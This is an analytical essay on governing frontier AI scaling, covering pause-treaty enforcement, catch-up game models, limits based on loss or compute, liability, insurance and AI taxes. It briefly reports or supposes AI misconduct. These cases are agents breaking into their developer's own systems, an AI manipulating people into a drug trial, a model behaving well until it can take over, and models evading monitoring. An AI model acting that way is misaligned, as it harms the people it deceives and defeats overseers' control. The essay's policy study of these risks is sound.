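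Leaving the treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which a country must hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A country leaving to build superintelligence would presumably refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

### What wears enforcement down

Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He helped write the draft treaty, and is not the Matthew Barnett who warned of a pause without end. He sorts the possible failures by whether governments could undo them:

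| What goes wrong | Could governments undo it? |
|---|---|
| Better methods cut the compute that a dangerous model needs | Almost impossible |
| Models become dangerous by running longer, without more training | Almost impossible |
| Somebody trains or releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Developers learn to train across many small sites | Difficult |
| Chips spread to places where inspectors can't find them | Difficult |
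| Chip owners learn to fool the monitoring | Yes |
| Countries refuse inspection | Yes |

Researchers who have learned a better method will still know it if politicians reverse the refusals. This is a good argument for acting on the technical problems first, even while there is no political support for a pause.

Better methods do the most predictable damage. If they keep improving threefold a year, a fixed limit gets looser and unregistered clusters get more dangerous:

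| Years after the limit is set | What 10^24 operations achieve, in the original year's terms | Largest unregistered cluster that keeps the danger constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | Less than one |

After two years, a legal training run could produce a model that would once have taken three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, and the owner of 16 unregistered H100s could match DeepSeek-V3 in about eight months. These figures assume that methods improve threefold a year, the bottom of the range that Barnett cites. At the top of the range, 60-fold a year, the safe cluster would shrink to less than one chip within the first year.

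Regulators could lower the limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this whenever a new model matches an older one's test scores with less compute, and the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission revise its compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval. That works for large training runs but doesn't solve the problem of small clusters, because inspectors can't visit everyone who owns a powerful computer, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try.

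Developers might also split a large training run across many clusters, each too small to require registration. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a skilled group might disguise it. Capability gains made while a model runs, after training, are a smaller problem for now. A model that becomes dangerous only by running for a long time on thousands of chips would need a data centre that inspectors already watch.

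Smuggled chips are harder to trace because their sales leave few accurate records. Renting chips abroad is a loophole mainly when the data centre is in a country outside the treaty. Inspections would cover chips in member countries no matter who rented them, and members could refuse to rent to outsiders.

Members of any arms treaty worry about secret state programmes. The draft would still allow lighter inspections of military and intelligence data centres, where a government would be most likely to cheat, because governments would otherwise refuse to join. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret facilities probably didn't exist yet. Barnett adds that governments which expect a ban may stockpile chips before it starts, so a long public debate about a pause could make one harder to enforce.

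### Can governments restrict research?

Barnett thinks a pause of more than a few months would need some restriction on research, because better methods make any limit on compute less effective. The draft treaty would ban work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

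Governments would have a fairly small group to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials would interview them, track their jobs and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Developers of medium-sized models would also have to use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar one in their code would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

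The wider circle includes about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and millions who know the basics. A few of them could work on a new approach with ordinary computers without attracting attention, and a single idea can greatly reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut compute requirements about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

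American law might not allow such a ban either. Since 1946 the US has treated information on nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The courts haven't settled whether that is constitutional. The government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an account of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

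A research ban would probably still slow progress a great deal. Most researchers want legal, well-paid jobs and the chance to publish, which a ban would take away for this kind of work. A ban would be much less reliable at preventing a single breakthrough.

AI that does research would undermine the ban more thoroughly, because governments can't interview it or track its employment. The draft lets people run existing models freely, on the grounds that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence much. That is now doubtful, given how much of Anthropic's code its own models write. Barnett counts any model that can substantially automate AI research as dangerous in itself. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Even the largest downloadable models are only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary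 hard drive, and nobody can prove to a rival that they have deleted every copy. Inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as how people train them, down to very small clusters.

Even measuring how much AI speeds up research is difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on extensive access to the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous. Treaty inspectors would face the same problems with a foreign government that had more to hide.

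### How long the other side has to respond

Catching a cheat helps only if the other country can restart its own research before the cheat gets ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long that leaves, using his model of the takeoff period with two countries. The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first supply 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up. In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time is

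T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. During a pause that both countries respect, G stays the same. But if chip factories keep running, a secret programme that starts later has more compute, so a is higher and T is shorter. After 12 months of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after 24 months in 5.7. The leader would still look just as far ahead.

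Gan then asks when countries would keep such an agreement voluntarily. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 in an open race, which is also what it gets if the other side catches it in time. With a probability q of being caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

which means q must be at least 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to achieve that, so they need to search harder and monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from having an agreement instead of a race.

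| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 in month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer worth keeping. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out any agreement. A country that needed two months to restart its research could rely on the agreement only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and verifying it, would extend the agreement to month 25.5 by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable.

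A pause is harder to establish between closely matched rivals. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause. At the standard monitoring cost, the agreement could then never begin.

Month 18.9 is a poor basis for planning a treaty, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. The standard of deterrence is also low, since a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Few governments would accept that when the stakes are this high. In Gan's main case, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause, while the leader keeps waiting, gets ahead for a while, but the leader still finishes the takeoff period first. The shrinking window therefore matters most if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example to an army.

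As long as compute keeps growing, each month of compliance leaves less time to respond to a breach. This trend is more reliable than the model's specific date. Freezing the chip supply would stop the decline in the model, although secret improvements in methods could still shorten the catch-up time. For this reason, the draft treaty would let its council cap yearly chip production.

An agreement also has to cover what happens after the pause. In Gan's model, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish the takeoff period can end the danger from both. If the other country carries on, the risk is 79 percent.

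### What should a limit measure?

Training compute is easy to define but is becoming a worse measure of what a model can do each year, so developers have been looking for a better one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes the post's two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence gets and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

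The suggested measure is perplexity, as in Pachocki's proposal. Suppose a model predicts the last three tokens of a text and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4, the model's typical probability for the correct token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would score 2. A shared limit might then forbid training a model that scores below 3 until developers can monitor such models properly.

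Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is about right for Pachocki's version, which would let each company decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough, but too harsh if someone independent makes that decision.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures for pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. He values loss because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of his article, describes three drawbacks he sees in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, companies can shift it by changing how they train or test, and a cap on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

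Loss does not reliably track capability, so a limit on loss could stop the wrong models. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Companies also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast each company's figure is falling. A shared test text would let them compare the losses directly, if every company could keep it out of its training data.

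According to oaoage, Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute. These measures would give a fuller picture than loss, but most are harder for an outsider to check.

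How a company divides its compute may be the most useful of these for enforcement. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a cap on the compute that companies use to make models more capable, including through reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Safety research and product development would be exempt, so companies would be tempted to relabel capabilities work as one of these. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer a definition that counts too much to one that counts too little, and would drop the exemptions if they proved too hard to judge. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but then developers couldn't use the compute they saved for safety. Under a treaty between rivals, inspectors could at least compare a company's declared use of its chips with what the chips were doing. They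 would have to trust the company much more if they relied on a loss figure it had calculated itself.

### The United States and China

No treaty between the US and China limits the training of AI. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt, and later plans still put a halt years away. In Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A five-year pause would far outlast the agreements in Gan's examples unless monitoring became much cheaper or chip production stopped growing.

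For now, the US relies on export controls, which restrict sales of AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls help a future pause by keeping chips in fewer places, where inspectors can count them, but they may also encourage China to build factories that foreign suppliers can't cut off. In Gan's model, the controls delay the follower less than secrecy does. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to the 12 months it needs to catch up, while halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's ideas adds 2.9 months. Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

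Export controls would also be part of the bargaining. The draft treaty would normally allow members to sell chips to each other but not to anyone else, which would give countries a reason to join. The US would give up much of its hardware advantage over China in return for inspections, and Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives away America's lead in AI.

Restraint by the US alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, half of Gan's figure. A badly designed American rule could also increase the danger. In Gan's model, capping the leader's monthly risk while the follower races raises the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most at the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. A steady limit that puts 5 percent of the leader's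 compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety lowers the probability to 41 percent.

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with steps that need much less trust than a halt. The two governments could set up hotlines for AI emergencies and agree on how to test downloadable models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Each could also start mapping the locations of the world's AI chips without needing the other's consent, a task that gets harder the longer they wait.

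## Could liability and insurance make developers bear the risk?

Unlike a pause, liability doesn't need inspectors or a treaty between rival countries, because courts already make people pay for harm they cause. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says the main advantage of liability is that legislators don't have to know how to make AI safe. He argues that the companies have most of the expertise, so the law should let them work out the precautions and make them pay when they fail. Liability that worked perfectly would remove the hazard externality, which accounts for about a third of the extra danger from racing in Gan's main case.

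### How much care a developer would take

Suppose an AI accident would cost other people $100 million and has a 10 percent chance of happening. The developer can reduce that chance by spending on safety, but each million dollars reduces it by less than the one before.

| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm that the last $1 million prevents | Saving to a developer that pays for a quarter of the harm |
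|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | – |
| $1 million | 6% | $4 million | $1 million |
| $2 million | 4% | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| $3 million | 3% | $1 million | $0.25 million |
| $4 million | 2.5% | $0.5 million | $0.13 million |

A developer that pays for all the harm will spend $3 million, because a fourth million would prevent only half a million dollars of harm. Economists call this the efficient level of care. The developer spends until one more dollar prevents just one dollar of the expected harm that it would have to pay for. If some victims never sue and others can't prove their case, it might expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm. It would then stop after the first million and leave the chance of an accident twice as high.

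### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, the usual rule in American law, victims must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that reasonable care would have prevented the injury. Under strict liability, they only have to prove that the developer's activity caused the harm. Courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that courts should treat the training and release of powerful, poorly understood AI the same way.

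In theory, either rule can produce efficient care. If a court set the standard at $3 million in the example above, the developer would spend $3 million to avoid paying damages. But nobody knows the right standard for a frontier model. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts in practice compare a company with its industry's best practices. If the whole industry is careless, a careless developer may be safe from lawsuits.

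The choice of rule matters even more for scaling, because negligence influences how carefully developers scale, but strict liability also influences how far they scale. Under negligence, when a driver hits someone with a large SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects that courts likewise won't ask whether a developer should have trained a model at all. Suppose a new model would earn $50 million but cause $80 million of expected harm even with every standard precaution. Under negligence, the developer would take the precautions, release the model and keep the $50 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $30 million, so it would wait.

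Strict liability can also deter releases that would benefit society. If the same model gave the public $100 million of benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, society would gain from its release, but the developer would still hold it back. Weil replies that if the benefits exceed the risks, customers should be willing to pay prices that cover the liability. That argument works for a coding assistant but less well for a scientific discovery that everyone can copy.

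### A company can only lose what it has

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. Suppose a company of that size trains a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss to the public is $100 billion. The company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most 1 percent of $1.75 trillion, or $17.5 billion. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof".

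Safety spending can fall even more steeply than the expected bill. Suppose every $10 billion of safety work halves the chance of this disaster. The company will choose the spending s, in billions of dollars, that minimises

s + 0.01 × 2^(−s/10) × L

where L is the loss it would bear. If it bore the whole $10 trillion, it would spend about $28 billion and cut the chance to 0.14 percent. Because it can lose only $1.75 trillion, it spends about $2.8 billion and leaves the chance at 0.82 percent.

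Even the $17.5 billion may overstate what liability adds. A disaster on this scale could destroy the company's value even if nobody sued, so shareholders would already have that reason to be careful. Victims would also collect much less than $1.75 trillion, because the share price would collapse and suppliers with unpaid computing contracts would claim the same assets.

For smaller disasters, the largest developers can pay more than they could a year ago. Trout asked in 2025 which of them could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have had to raise the money from investors. Both now have about $130 billion in cash. Ordinary damages should therefore give them some incentive to prevent accidents costing tens of billions,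 though not the disasters that pause campaigners fear most.

### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay before a disaster happens. When an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when too few people volunteer, manipulates others into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and for releasing a system whose tendency to deceive people might have led to a catastrophe.

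In Filan's interview, Weil imagines a system that might kill a million people (one chance in 10,000) or wipe out humanity (one in a million). American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the expected loss is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. Almost all of this $81 billion bill depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. If a jury believed an expert who put that probability at one in 10 million, the bill would drop to $9 billion.

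Weil thinks juries can be imprecise as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the amount they expect to pay. Errors this large weaken that argument. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it escapes part of any award that is much too high but benefits fully from one that is much too low. It would therefore pay too little on average even if juries were unbiased.

The scheme also works only if there are enough near misses. If there are n near misses for every catastrophe, the company must pay 1/n of the catastrophe's cost for each one. The table applies this to a $10 trillion disaster and a company that can pay $10 billion each time, which is roughly the most that insurance policies now cover, according to Weil.

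| Near misses per catastrophe | Damages needed in each to cover a $10 trillion disaster | Largest disaster that payments of $10 billion can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| 100 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $1 trillion | $100 billion |

The recent hacking incidents suggest that near misses are fairly common for careless agents. But such incidents may be rare for a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to take over, which is the case where people most need a deterrent. Weil accepts this and says that if warning shots prove unlikely, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

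Some near misses have no outside victim who could sue, such as when an agent deceives only the company that built it. Hugging Face could bring a claim over the July break-in, but OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where the only victim was OpenAI itself. Developers could also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the larger danger. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his paper, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate yet another number.

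Liability is also hard to apply when a developer causes harm indirectly. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps weaker rivals catch up. The leading laboratories may then hurry and take less care. If one of them causes an accident, the victims can't realistically sue the developer that published the details. Liability therefore misses one of the main ways one company's scaling endangers everyone, by making other companies go faster. It also has little influence on governments, or on foreign developers with no local assets for a court to seize.

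American courts could adopt strict liability for AI on their own, but Weil's punitive damages would probably need legislation. Current law allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that didn't happen to anyone. The Constitution also limits their size. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. Under Weil's scheme, a near miss that did $10 million of harm might lead to punitive damages of $10 billion, a thousand times as much. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that was likely as well as the harm that occurred, which would support his proposal.

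Courts are also slow. Weil points out that they can't announce a policy until a case reaches them. If the most dangerous period lasts 18 months, as in Gan's model, it could end before the first appeal. For reasons like these, the researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the problem that outsiders bear most of the risk. His critics have the better argument on catastrophes, but his case is strong for the hacking, fraud and injuries that AI agents can cause now.

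Anthropic took a narrower position in 2024, telling California legislators that companies should be held responsible for actual catastrophes if their safety plans fell short of best practice. Weil objected that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that the best practices of a young field may not be good enough.

### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Developers would pay premiums now for losses that may come later, which matters if the people who run AI companies are unusually optimistic. Insurers can also set conditions, just as cyber insurers often require customers to protect their accounts with a second login step. An AI insurer could refuse to cover hacking tests unless the developer isolated them from the internet and let an outsider check.

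Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones more and making them pay the first part of any loss. Compulsory insurance makes AI safer only if these measures outweigh the carelessness.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks liability and insurance could make developers bear the risk if the law is narrow and demanding. It would require only the few frontier developers to buy cover, for named catastrophes and with a limit of at least $2 billion. They couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its own parent, because the parent would still be judging its own risk. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together, because it could borrow their engineers and pay for safety research that helps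 them all. If the developers refused to form one, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk.

The premium would be too small to change developers' plans. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and mostly to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Even at 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Insurance would therefore have to influence developers mainly through the conditions attached to the policy.

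A strict insurance requirement could amount to a pause. Under Weil's plan, a company could train an advanced model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the company could afford. If every insurer refused, training would stop without a legislative vote to halt it. Some supporters of a pause might welcome that outcome. Trout calls it a pyrrhic victory, so he wants a mutual insurer or a compulsory pool ready to provide the cover.

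### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million this year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost never see more than 130, so premiums of a little over $13,000 each are enough. If all 10,000 instead use the same AI model and a single fault affects them all, the average yearly loss is still $100 million, but in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other year there are 10,000 claims worth $10 billion. An insurer that charges for the average loss will go bankrupt if that year comes before it has saved enough to pay them.

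Trout puts the spare capital of the whole American property and casualty insurance industry at about $1.1 trillion. A $10 trillion disaster would cost about nine times that amount.

Insurers also prefer to set prices from past losses, and there are none from catastrophic AI accidents. Trout's review of other catastrophes shows that insurers can sometimes estimate a risk well without them. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest official estimate was once in 20,000 years. Later accident data fitted the insurers' estimate better. But insurers had included terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge until the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers handle dangers they have thought of much better than dangers they haven't. People have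 at least thought of takeover by an AI system, but nobody has the kind of engineering data on it that nuclear insurers had on reactors in 1981.

Even wording an insurance policy is difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity should have.

Many insurers now exclude AI from their policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a standard clause that removes generative AI from commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that most businesses hold. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and found no replacement cover from a state-licensed insurer. By November, exclusions were spreading through professional liability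 policies too, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. They may now demand that developers accept more of the risk in their contracts, which would be a small reform of incentives without government planning. The exclusions could also create demand for specialist policies. American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, for example, and the nuclear industry has a separate scheme to cover them.

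### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957 because electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without affordable insurance. Reactor owners bear all the liability for harm to the public and give up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the act caps what they pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the layers:

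| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant where it happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | Up to $15.0 billion, or $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more |
| Any further damage | Congress decides | No set amount |

The cap is about $16.3 billion. The owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of the worst accidents might wait more than six years for all the money. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion, but the limit for a similar accident in the US would be $47.8 billion.

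Claims from an American nuclear accident have not yet exceeded the first layer of insurance. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly paid evacuated families' living expenses, and they eventually paid about $71 million in total. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The average plant now pays $1.5 million a year for $500 million of private cover, or 0.3 percent of the amount insured. The rates Trout expects for AI are at least 20 times as high.

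The evidence that this made plants safer is suggestive. Insurers send engineers to inspect each site and charge more where they find problems. Trout reports that these surcharges match the regulator's findings and a private safety index fairly well. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants* (Gudgel, 2023) also finds a relationship between premiums and safety. Insurers can therefore recognise a dangerous plant, but it is unclear whether they made plants safer, because government inspectors were working on the same ones.

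The industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, may have done more. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), describes how one company ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then sent them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the chief executive's removal. Plant owners had good reason to support such a body, because an accident at any plant could make them all lose money and public trust.

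A pool of AI companies would be much smaller. With three equal developers, each would pay a third of the pooled cost of an accident, whoever caused it, so the hazard externality in Gan's race would remain. The pool would give developers a reason to watch each other, but only close inspection could make up for their weaker incentive to be careful.

The effect of a liability cap also depends on how much the developer is worth. Trout suggested in 2024 that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful. A $200 billion cap would hardly have reduced what OpenAI or Anthropic stood to lose then, because each was worth less than that. Each is now worth more than $1 trillion, so the same cap would protect most of its value from lawsuits. In the example of a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the cap would lower the company's expected legal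 bill from as much as $17.5 billion to $2 billion.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because he thinks a liability cap suits a law meant to compensate victims, not one meant to prevent catastrophes. Regulators also know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write such safety rules for advanced AI. Congress originally limited nuclear liability so that companies would build more reactors, and a similar law could easily encourage AI developers to scale faster.

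### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if nobody proves negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

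The directive does little about catastrophic risk from scaling. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a hospital or a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into. In most cases a manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That could be a good defence for a developer whose model did something unprecedented. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

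The US has no federal liability law for AI, though many have been proposed. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Criminal penalties avoid part of the problem of limited assets, since bankruptcy doesn't release an executive from a prison sentence. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties, who have no contract to protect them, to sue developers.

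Other proposals would limit liability or the states' power to create it. A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers from suits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish technical details. A House draft from June 2026 would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that company liability is among their priorities for January.

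States have gone further. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in mid-November. Trout would expect less from such a rule than from one that protects outsiders, because a company that hurts its own users already risks losing them. That reasoning is weaker when the users are children who have grown attached to a chatbot.

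### Character.AI

The leading test of liability for chatbots was a lawsuit against Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024, after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with one of the characters and then killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine make similar claims about ChatGPT in a case they brought against OpenAI in August 2025.

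Character.AI's bankruptcy is poor evidence that lawsuits alone can bring down an AI company, because the company blamed high development costs. It filed on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) offered all or substantially all of the company's assets for sale. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

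That sum is less than the company's debts, and other creditors also have claims on it. At the regulators' figure of $10 million a life, it would pay for three deaths. The app had more than 20 million monthly users, which shows that a company can be in a position to do far more harm than it can pay for. Plaintiffs are better off when they also have a claim against a richer defendant, as Garcia had against Google, because in most American states victims can collect the full damages from any defendant the court finds liable.

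Character.AI says its service will keep running. Buyers in a bankruptcy sale can usually take the assets free of old debts, so the product may survive even though claims against the company are not paid in full. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that, two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. Such conditions can bind a new owner even when the old one has no money left for damages.

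## Could taxes and subsidies change how much firms scale?

A tax collects money from a company in advance, whether or not it goes on to do harm, while a court can make the company pay only after it has done harm and only if it still has the money. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that governments could use taxes to correct harmful behaviour as well as to raise revenue. A corrective tax on each extra unit of an activity equals the cost that unit imposes on other people.

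Suppose dumping a barrel of waste saves the dye factory's owner $10 in treatment and kills $30 worth of fish. A tax of $30 a barrel makes treatment cheaper than dumping, so the owner treats the waste. If some barrels would cost $50 to treat, the owner dumps those and pays the tax, which is better for the factory and the fishery together. The government has to know the harm per barrel and the number of barrels, but not how to run a dye factory.

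A tax base is the quantity a government measures to calculate a tax. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that the base should track the harm as closely as possible, that officials must be able to verify it, and that taxpayers must be able to reduce it. Barrels of waste easily meet these criteria. AI has no equivalent base, because officials could measure the compute used in a training run fairly well but not how dangerous the run is.

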